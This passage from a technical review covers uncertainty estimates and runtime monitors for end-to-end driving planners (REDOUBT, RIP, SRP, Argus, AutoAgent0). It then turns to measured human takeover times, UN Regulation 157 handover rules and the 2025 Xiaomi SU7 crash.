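REDOUBT clearly beat the older methods, but it still missed more than half of the rare scenarios at this threshold. Out of 1,000 scenarios in nuPlan's proportions, 950 familiar and 50 rare, it would reject about 48 familiar ones and 19 to 22 rare ones, so roughly seven in ten rejections would be of familiar scenarios.

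Rare scenario types may also be easier to recognise than a new city. Wiederer and colleagues' density module scored 74% to 76% in these tests, compared with 57% on Shifts. The comparison is imperfect because the underlying networks differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that REDOUBT would reach 82% to 85% in Tel Aviv.

The second part also ranked errors better than earlier scores did. The next table gives areas under the error-retention curve in open-loop tests, where the error is the distance from the human's trajectory.

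| Planner | REDOUBT | Variance | Model averaging | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 0.263 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| PLUTO | 0.297 | 0.350 | 0.370 | 0.277 |
| GameFormer | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.324 | 0.273 |
| PlanScope | 0.296 | 0.338 | 0.367 | 0.279 |

The variance column is based on RIP, and the model-averaging score is the kind that Malinin and colleagues used on Shifts. REDOUBT closed between 35% and 73% of the gap between the variance score and a perfect ranking, but it had an advantage because its network was trained to predict the same error that this test measures. Wang and colleagues describe RIP's signal as disagreement among predicted trajectories, but RIP measures how much the models' scores for one trajectory vary. If the variance score in the table follows Wang and colleagues' description, the table doesn't test RIP's signal.

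Predicting actual violations was harder. In the closed-loop tests, REDOUBT predicted at-fault collisions with an AUROC of 73% to 76% and departures from the drivable area with an AUROC of 78% to 79%. When set to catch 95% of the collisions, it also raised alarms in 58% to 63% of the runs without a collision.

### What the 90.5% recall figure means

Wang and colleagues also report that the two parts together caught 90.5% of "potential unsafe scenarios". This sounds much better than the results above, mostly because of how they define unsafe. They count a familiar scene as unsafe only if the planner commits a violation, but they count every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the planner drives through it perfectly. The figure therefore largely measures how well REDOUBT recognises rare scenario types.

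Of the 90.5 percentage points, 78.6 come from unfamiliar scenes with violations, 10.7 from unfamiliar scenes without any, and 1.2 from familiar scenes with violations. If these categories describe what happened, the planners committed violations in at least about 80% of the unfamiliar scenes. That seems implausibly high, so the categories may instead reflect what REDOUBT predicted.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so an alarm that always rang would score 100%. Wang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the combined system. They compare its recall with 55.3% and 65.7% for older methods that use a single alarm, but adding a second alarm can only increase recall at a given threshold. In the same type of test, the scene score caught 38.5% of rare scenarios when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. To reach 90.5%, the system needs either a looser threshold or a plan alarm that goes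 off often, and either would probably stop the car in many harmless scenes.

The rarity of a scenario type is also an imperfect measure of novelty. Driving through a pick-up and drop-off area is classed as unfamiliar, though the area may look much like any other kerbside lane. Conversely, a car waiting behind another vehicle at the entrance to its first roundabout would count as being in a familiar scenario if the label describes only the waiting.

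### Benchmark rank and pedestrians

A developer could try to avoid unfamiliar failures by choosing the planner with the best benchmark score. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores predict behaviour near pedestrians. They ranked six publicly released driving models by their score on 783 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, and then by how often their plans kept at least 1.5 seconds away from a pedestrian in scenes with one near the car's path.

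| Model | Rank by NAVSIM score | Rank by keeping clear of pedestrians | Planned distance relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 1 | 4 | 1.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.13 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| DiffusionDrive | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| LTF | 5 | 2 | 0.79 |
| SimLingo | 6 | 6 | 2.19 |

The rank correlation was 0.09, close to zero. Ranking the models by open-loop error on nuScenes gave 0.43. Six models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The table suggests why the rankings differ. DiffusionDrive kept clear of pedestrians most often, and it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had.

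To test whether the models responded to pedestrians, Yang and colleagues edited the pedestrian out of 246 recorded scenes and compared the plans made with and without the pedestrian. The recorded car was often stationary, so they also told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would have been. They counted a response as avoidance if putting the pedestrian back moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. This happened in only 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9%.

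On a separate set of nuScenes images, adding an artificial night-time effect changed every model's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to drive faster in the darkened images.

These results are worrying, but the test was artificial. The models that use several past images may have received a sequence from a stationary car with a speed of 8 metres per second, and this mismatch could have affected their output. The tests were also open-loop, so they don't show whether a model would have braked a moment later. Every model except SimLingo had training data that overlapped with the collection these scenes come from, although the paper describes Singapore as a new site. The failed ranking is therefore better evidence about a difficult type of scene than about an unfamiliar city.

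Yang and colleagues separately tested a change of city. Before looking at the nuScenes results from Singapore, they wrote down seven predictions based on 88 images from Boston. Four held, including the ranking of the models by planned distance. The exact values often changed, which is a problem for abstention because a threshold depends on them.

### Why recordings and simulators disagree

On Shifts, RIP's uncertainty scores were no better than chance at detecting shift, but in CARLA RIP's variance gave a useful warning four seconds before a crash. One reason is that the score on Shifts was an average log-likelihood rather than a variance. In CARLA, a single model's log-likelihood also failed to predict crashes. The REDOUBT comparison is consistent with this, since variance ranked errors better than model averaging for three of the four planners.

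The tests also used different criteria for a good uncertainty score. On Shifts, the score had to be high in Tel Aviv even if the forecast there was excellent, while in CARLA it only had to be high before a crash. The change from the training data was also much smaller on Shifts, since Moscow's traffic probably contains most of the situations found in Tel Aviv. RIP's forecast error was 26% higher in the new cities than in Moscow, whereas the single-model planner failed in 80% of its runs at CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

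Every recorded scene also begins with a human driver in control. The models may disagree most in positions that a planner reaches through its own compounding errors, and open-loop recordings don't contain those positions.

Recordings offer more variety and scale than simulator tests. CARNOVEL's main results come from 16 routes, while Shifts has tens of thousands of test scenes with real drivers. That many scenes can reveal false alarms that a small simulator test would miss. If an alarm never went off in all 26,865 familiar test scenes, engineers could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate in such scenes was below about one in 9,000. That limit is still much higher than the one in 400,000 from the earlier example, but 50 simulated crashes can't establish a limit close to one in 9,000.

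Recordings can't show the consequences of the car's choices. If a planner turned left at a roundabout, an open-loop test would record an error of several metres, whether or not another car was coming. If it waited at the entrance two seconds longer than the human had, it could get a similar error for a safe decision. If it abstained and braked, the recording could not show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. The closed-loop mode of nuPlan fills this gap by simulating how other road users react, but its results depend on how realistic those reactions are.

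## Monitors attached to finished driving models

RIP requires training several planners on the same recordings, which takes a lot of computation if each is a large end-to-end model. Engineers can instead leave one finished model unchanged and attach a monitor, a separate program that estimates whether the model's current plan is reliable. The monitor only raises an alarm, so another program must slow the car or take over.

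Monitors differ in the information they use. Some examine the model's input, such as camera images, and estimate how unusual it is. Others use the network's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing a plan, which may reveal a problem that the plan doesn't show. A third kind checks the output, as EnDfuser's braking rule does when it compares the speeds of sampled trajectories. REDOUBT combines internal state with output.

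### Reconstructing the input image

Pomerleau gave ALVINN an early signal of this kind. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), he added a second set of outputs to the network, one for each of the 960 pixels in its camera image, and trained it both to steer and to reproduce the image. Both tasks relied on the same small layer of hidden units, which had room only for features common in the training images, such as the position of the road's edges. The network should therefore reproduce an unfamiliar image badly.

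The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the pixels of the original and reconstructed images. The error is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 if the two images are unrelated. Correlation is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can change even on a familiar road.

Pomerleau took a network trained on one-lane roads and tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The network's steering error, measured against a person's steering at each point, had a correlation of 0.92 with the reconstruction error. Much of this correlation probably comes from the change of road, so the result is better evidence that the method detects a new kind of road than that it detects single mistakes on a familiar one.

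The van drove faster when the reconstruction error was low. Pomerleau also used the error to choose between networks. He ran a one-lane and a two-lane network on the same images, and each had a low error on its own kind of road and a high error on the other. Steering with whichever network had the lowest error let the van drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. The error can also show that none of the networks suits the road, which a method that only ranks them can't do.

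This monitor was part of the driving model, since the network learned both tasks together. Pomerleau warned that encoding irrelevant details could make the steering worse, though he saw no sign of this in his tests. He attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. Large modern driving models have many hidden units and train on a wide range of situations.

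Recent results for unusual input are much weaker. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) adapted SelfOracle, a later reconstruction monitor, to simulated scenes given to a modern driving model. They trained its networks on about 126,000 images from ordinary drives. One version flagged 3 of 9 unsafe plans and 16 of 91 safe ones. Another flagged none of the unsafe plans and 3 safe ones. They acknowledge that SelfOracle might do better in its original setting.

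In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) measured how unusual the camera features of the driving model VAD were on nuScenes recordings. This measure predicted bad plans no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 50.0%.

### A racing car that slows when unsure

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a monitor on a real, student-built autonomous race car that follows a track marked by coloured cones. The car's main software locates the cones, plans a path and requests a speed. A separate classifier uses the camera image to predict whether the track ahead is straight or has an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A hard turn bends more than 60 degrees away from the car's heading.

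The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", instead of dividing that belief between them. The researchers convert these beliefs into a probability for each class and compute the entropy, which is 0 if the classifier is certain and 2.81 bits if all seven classes are equally likely.

The classifier labelled 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Most of its errors were between neighbouring classes, such as easy and medium turns. Its entropy was generally higher on 268 images with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns, none of which appeared in training.

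The car scaled its speed according to the entropy:

| Entropy | Speed, relative to the planner's request |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (throttle cut) |

These thresholds allow a lot of uncertainty. An entropy of 2.2 bits is equivalent to 4.6 equally likely classes, yet the car still drives at full speed when the entropy is below that value.

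On a regular course, the car followed the requested speed closely for the first 35 seconds, but then the rule slowed it in more complex turns, sometimes nearly to a stop. On an unfamiliar track with random and fallen cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6 and the rule repeatedly cut the speed to almost zero. Manchingal and colleagues don't report how often the car hit cones or left the track with and without the rule, so the test doesn't show whether the rule made driving safer.

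A closed track also has no other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic rules. An unnecessary stop there only delays the car, but on a public road the driver behind might not stop in time. The classifier doesn't take the planned path as input, so its uncertainty can be low on a turn that the planner is about to take badly.

### Reading a driving model's internal state

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attached a monitor to three end-to-end models: DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Each model internally represents the scene as lists of numbers (vectors) for other road users, for the car's own motion and plan, and for the map. The monitor, called SRP, learns one set of weights for each of these three sources and uses it to give every vector x a risk score, ℓ = w·x + b. It then combines the N scores into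 one:

g = log[(1/N) Σₙ exp(ℓₙ)]

This lets one dangerous vehicle stand out among many harmless ones. If nine vectors score 0 and one scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5, while g is about 2.8.

Each model drove 220 simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. The researchers trained SRP on 132 of them, used 44 to select its settings, and tested it on the other 44. SRP learned to predict whether the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds.

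The researchers compared SRP with three monitors. The best of these, temporal consistency, measures how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed. The other two test how the plan would fare if nearby traffic moved differently, and their AUROCs were between 50% and 68%. In the table, every monitor raises false alarms in at most 5% of safe frames. "Risky frames" are those within two seconds before a failure. A missed failure counts as zero in the average warning.

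| Driving model | Monitor | AUROC | Risky frames flagged | Failures caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 83.3% | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 71.5% | 14.5% | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 86.8% | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 75.1% | 17.5% | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | SRP | 85.3% | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
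| VAD | Temporal consistency | 81.0% | 28.0% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

The last two columns are weak evidence by themselves, because a single alert in the two seconds before a failure counts as catching it. An alarm that rang at random in 5% of frames, independently each time, would ring at least once over 40 frames in 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% of cases, with an average warning of about 1.2 seconds. This isn't a fair comparison, because real alarms tend to come in runs. The share of risky frames flagged is more informative, since it would be 5% for the random alarm and was 30% to 56% for SRP.

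When SRP caught a failure, its warning came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared). It could just stop for a stationary obstacle, but not by braking gently. False alarms in 5% of frames would add up to about three minutes per hour, far too much to brake hard for every alarm.

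Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table using the test routes themselves. In a more realistic test, they kept thresholds from the earlier validation routes and applied them to 220 new routes. False alarms occurred in 2.7% to 6.4% of frames, and SRP caught 69% to 72% of failures. SRP added only 2 to 6 milliseconds of computation on a data-centre chip. The researchers measured only detection, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would have prevented any failures.

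A monitor may not need the driving model's internal state. Advani and colleagues trained small networks to predict when VAD's plan would deviate from the human's trajectory by more than 2 metres on average, or would cause a collision that the human's did not. A network that used VAD's internal planning state had an AUROC of 84.4%. One that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned trajectory reached 90.0%, and adding the internal state to these inputs gave 89.0%.

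Part of that result is unsurprising, since the distance from the human's trajectory depends on the planned trajectory. But the internal state also failed to help predict contact with the road's edge, even though the simpler network had no map. The simpler network's AUROC was 81.8%, compared with 80.2% when the internal state was included.

The two studies are compatible, because the monitors that SRP beat used hand-designed scores, while Advani and colleagues trained theirs on examples of failure. SRP's advantage may therefore come from its training as much as from its access to the network. SRP's own results are consistent with this explanation. When Liang and colleagues removed the vectors for DriveTransformer's own motion and plan, the share of failures caught on the new routes fell from 68% to 41%, while removing the map vectors made almost no difference. A direct test would be to train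 a monitor on the plans and failures from the same simulated routes. The nuScenes test can't answer the question because it was open-loop, and it too measured only detection.

### Comparing written reasoning with the trajectory

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text as input and produces text and actions. In driving, it typically writes a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and then outputs a trajectory. The explanation may not be the real cause of the trajectory, but if the two disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and a monitor can check for such disagreement.

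Yu and colleagues tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They collected 150 explanations with their trajectories in scenes reconstructed from real drives. People judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because the explanations described something that wasn't there, such as a slow car in the wrong lane. Explanations for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, while explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

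Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. To detect these cases, the researchers gave a language model each explanation with its planned positions and asked it to rate how well they agreed, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

Many of these errors came from bends in the road. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and the car did move left within it. When the researchers added each position's distance from the lane centre, the monitor caught 21 mismatches with only 4 false alarms.

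Mismatches were a useful sign of danger, since 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The best version of the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. These rates are uncertain because there were only nine unsafe plans. In deliberately hazardous scenes, that version flagged 7 of 15 unsafe plans.

Five of those 15 unsafe plans matched their explanations, so a consistent plan can still be wrong. At its first roundabout, for example, a model could write "turn left at the junction" and plan exactly that, into oncoming traffic. The test also excluded the 50 unreliable explanations, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. People had identified these explanations by hand, but a car would need to screen them out automatically.

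Speed is another obstacle, because the driving model makes ten plans a second and one large open-weight judge took a median of 3.75 seconds per plan. A specialised model that outputs only probabilities took 0.1 seconds and caught 23 mismatches, but it raised 22 false alarms. Yu and colleagues also measured only detection, using recorded plans.

### Checking the plan and taking over

Two other systems intervene while the car is driving. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the movements of the car and nearby road users for the next three seconds and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. It also checks whether the car is stuck. If enough recent plans look dangerous, a rule-based planner takes over until the driving model has produced enough safe plans in a row.

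In simulation, Argus prevented 64% of violations by three driving models and raised their driving scores by 150% on average. One of the two benchmarks supplied perfect information about the surroundings, which a real car wouldn't have. Argus's decisions to take over had a reported F₃ score of 0.899, a measure that weights missed dangers much more heavily than false alarms. A monitor that caught every danger could score 0.899 even if more than half of its takeovers were unnecessary.

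*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that can also look for a way out. It combines a separate object detector with laser and radar data, then checks every proposed trajectory with a score adapted from the NAVSIM benchmark:

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the system predicts a collision soon. D is 1 if the trajectory ends in a lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the car would come dangerously close to a pedestrian. The terms in brackets reward keeping enough time before a possible collision (T), progress along the route (E) and staying near a lane centre (L). A trajectory passes if it scores at least 0.43. If T is 0 and everything else is perfect, the score is 7/12, or 0.58, and the trajectory passes. If any two of T, E and L are 0, it scores at most 5/12, or 0.42, and fails.

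When no trajectory passes, a language model that can process images chooses one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The software generates several versions of that manoeuvre and checks them with the same score. If all fail, the software tells the language model why, and the model can choose again, up to three calls in total. If still nothing passes, the car brakes.

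The researchers added these parts one at a time to the driving model SparseDriveV2 on the 200 routes of Fail2Drive:

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the trajectory check, braking if nothing passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
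| The same, with exact scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that only brakes can get stuck. The recovery planner got the car moving again, but with more collisions than braking alone. On the unfamiliar routes, the full system raised the success rate from 52.7% to 81.0%. It also helped two other driving models on Fail2Drive and three models on a second benchmark with photorealistic scenes, though the ride became less comfortable on the second benchmark.

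A stricter check isn't always better, because it can cause more timeouts. On 34 routes, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 reduced collisions from two to zero but increased timeouts from two to 12.

The researchers also tried a monitor based on uncertainty, which slowed the car when SparseDriveV2 gave similar scores to many of its candidate trajectories. On 160 routes, this monitor lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%, while the full AutoAgent0 system raised it to 83.8%. This is direct evidence that acting on an uncertainty signal can make driving worse. However, the signal came from one model's scores, so the experiment doesn't test the disagreement between models that RIP uses.

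The gains from AutoAgent0 may not carry over fully to real roads. SparseDriveV2 drives from cameras alone, so some of the improvement probably comes from the additional sensors. The simulation also pauses while the language model chooses a manoeuvre, which takes a median of 4.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 65 metres in that time. The delay matters less if the car is blocked and stationary, but the system would need another safeguard against sudden dangers.

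### Warning time, false alarms and effect on driving

Because the studies use different definitions of failure, the figures in this table give only a rough comparison.

| Monitor | Warning time | False alarms | Did intervening improve driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau | No figure | No figure | Probably; one van drove on several kinds of road |
| Manchingal and colleagues | No figure | Near-stops on a regular course | Unknown; the car slowed down |
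| Liang and colleagues | 0.7–1.2 s on average | Up to 5% of safe frames | Detection only |
| Advani and colleagues | No figure | No fixed alarm rate | Detection only |
| Yu and colleagues | No figure | 18 of 91 safe plans | Detection only |
| Argus | Checks 3 s ahead | No separate figure | Yes, in simulation |
| AutoAgent0 | Checks each plan before the car drives it | No separate figure | Yes, in simulation |

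The strongest evidence of better driving comes from Argus and AutoAgent0, which check for specific dangers rather than measuring how unfamiliar a scene is. These checks work in an unfamiliar scene if the detector finds the relevant objects and the rules cover the danger.

Such rules can miss a wrong-way turn at the roundabout. AutoAgent0 gives full marks for ending in any driving lane, whatever the direction of traffic. If the roundabout is empty, a left turn the wrong way round could pass with 7/12, even with no credit for progress. The system also compares the trajectory with the route instruction, but this turn would match "turn left". It might therefore reject the plan only after detecting an oncoming car.

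## Experiments on handing control back to a human driver

An alarm about a bad plan is useful only if the car has a backup driver, which in many cars is the person in the driver's seat. Researchers have measured how long people need to take over from an automated car and how well they drive afterward.

### Who must be ready to drive

The driver's duties depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car must reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stop) without human help.

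*Evidence review exploring human factors advanced driver assistance systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK Department for Transport, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities at Level 2.

To return control to the driver, a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver has to notice it, put down any phone or book, look at the road, understand the scene and then act. At roadworks, for example, understanding the scene means working out which lane is closed and whether there is a gap in the next one.

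### Measured takeover times

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Human Factors*) is the widest recent survey, covering 100 articles. It defines takeover time as the time between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%.

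The review cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and co-authors that covered 520 cases and drew largely on simulator studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

Takeovers in real cars were faster. Favarò and co-authors collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. These drivers were probably test staff whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how fast someone watching a film would respond.

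Traffic can delay a driver's response more than a phone call does. In experiments by Körber and co-authors, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Reading may take more attention than a phone call. In an experiment by Li and co-authors, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older drivers took 4.33 seconds, even though the situation wasn't urgent. Körber's team found no significant difference between age groups, so the effect of age is unclear.

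A few drivers take far longer than the rest, which an average doesn't show. Among the older readers, the standard deviation was 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, one in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.

The effect of fatigue is harder to measure in seconds. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue from drowsiness, since a long, monotonous drive can wear out a driver who isn't sleepy, but both make it harder to regain awareness of the road. Pan, Logan and colleagues warn in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* that automation can make drivers drowsier.

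### Touching the wheel and driving well

A driver can take hold of the wheel without knowing what to do next. Two studies in the *Human Factors* review found that the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because this movement is partly a reflex. The time until their first deliberate input varied much more.

Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that even that input is an incomplete sign of readiness, because looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready," which could mean that the driver has understood the scene or is just complying.

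Across the literature, drivers given less time to take over tend to respond faster but worse, with more overreaction. In an experiment by Gold and co-authors, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds before the car reached its limit, and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Gold's team found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with 7 seconds, which is a common limit in these experiments.

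Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Using the time limits that earlier studies recommended, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, or nearly 9 seconds in total. This total is at best a rough guide, because five of the 11 studies they list tested only two limits and all five recommended the longer one, so the best limit could be longer still.

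Giving drivers more time to take over improves safety only up to a point. If a request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

The table converts these times into distance at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and compares them with two warnings from earlier sections. These are the disagreement between RIP's models, which researchers measured 4 seconds before simulated crashes, and the warning from SRP, the monitor that reads a driving model's internal state.

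| Interval | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover, manufacturers' cars | 1.14 s | 34 m |
| SRP's average warning, when it caught a failure | 1.4–1.7 s | 42–51 m |
| Average takeover, 2019 meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| RIP's crash-warning test | 4 s | 120 m |
| Common limit in experiments | 7 s | 210 m |
| Longer limit in some experiments | 10 s | 300 m |
| Slowest mean takeover, 2019 meta-analysis | 19.79 s | 594 m |

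With SRP's warning, the average driver in the meta-analysis would not have touched the controls before the crash. With 4 seconds' warning, that driver would start to act 38 metres from the obstacle. Even if they immediately braked hard (at 7 metres per second squared), they would hit a stationary obstacle at almost 70 km/h.

If the car itself braked at 4 metres per second squared from the moment of the warning, it would stop after 113 metres, before reaching the obstacle. An uncertainty warning of this length is therefore much more useful as a signal for the car to brake than as a request for the driver to take over. RIP's variance may also have been high earlier than 4 seconds before the crashes, but the test didn't measure that.

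### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The best-known rules for handover are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use such a system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. In the version that took effect in January 2023, handover works as follows:

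1. The car issues a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also switches off films and other entertainment on its built-in displays.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

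At 30 metres per second, a car that didn't slow down before step 4 would cover 300 metres while waiting and 113 metres while braking. At 130 km/h, the total would be about 524 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver less than 10 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle urgent dangers itself. The car must be able to stop for a blocked lane, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

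The car must also detect at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Without them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. During a demand, simply taking hold of the wheel turns the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. These checks don't measure whether the driver understands the scene.

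The regulation also requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control. Uncertainty estimates are meant to solve this problem. A planner that is confident in a wrong plan would not demand that the driver take over.

These rules are still changing. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would make manufacturers report critical incidents to the approval authority. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader global technical regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, alongside a corresponding UN Regulation.

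In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, which will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The regulation relies less on fixed tests than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It still allows handover. A British proposal on the draft, also on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), refers to a class of features that can transfer control to a "fallback user".

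### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui, China, and caught fire. The three university students in the car died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance feature that steers and changes lanes on highways. The driver was supposed to watch the road the whole time, so this was not a Level 3 handover.

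Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the opposite side of the road. The timeline below comes from data Xiaomi released, as reported by Fortune's *Xiaomi shares fall reports deadly SU7 EV accident* (2025), Carscoops and Global Times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The assistance feature is switched on; the car later warns that the driver isn't holding the wheel |
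| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to brake from 116 km/h |
| About 1 second later | The driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left and applies 31% braking |
| About 2 seconds after the warning | The driver steers 1 degree right and applies 38% braking |
| 2 to 4 seconds after the warning | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver responded in about a second, much faster than the average in the meta-analysis, but this wasn't enough. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, at an average rate of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared, which is less than gentle braking.

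Whether the car could have stopped in time depends on how long before the impact the warning came, which is uncertain. Hard braking from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres. If the warning came 4 seconds before the impact, the car covered roughly 120 metres in that time and could have stopped by braking hard immediately. If it came 2 seconds before, the car covered roughly 60 metres, and only an earlier warning or a successful swerve would have prevented a collision. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact about three seconds after the driver took over, which favours the longer interval.

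It is also unclear why the warning came so late. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) suggests that the system's difficulty in detecting small obstacles such as traffic cones may have contributed. TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* notes that the car was the standard version, which has no laser sensor, but that doesn't establish that one would have prevented the crash. The cause of the fire was also unresolved. Xiaomi believed it began in the cabin, not the battery, but had not yet had access to the car.

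Authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team, and the case was still open when Shen reported on it for the Chinese news site Jiemian. No official finding on the cause appears to be public. Road accident reports in China are usually not made public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. The published timeline therefore relies on the manufacturer's own data.

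### Does handover leave the hardest moments to the least prepared person?

Critics of handover argue that a car that abstains when its models disagree drives the easy scenes itself and hands the ones that are hardest for it to a person who may not have looked at the road for an hour. The measurements support much of this argument, since dense traffic, reading and fatigue all make a takeover slower or harder.

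One solution is to warn the driver earlier, which works well for events on a map, such as a motorway exit or registered roadworks. It works less well for uncertainty monitors, because an alarm sensitive enough to go off 10 seconds ahead will probably also go off in many harmless scenes. In the earlier example with a 1% false alarm rate, the car would alert the driver to take over about 36 times an hour, and drivers would soon stop responding or stop using the system.

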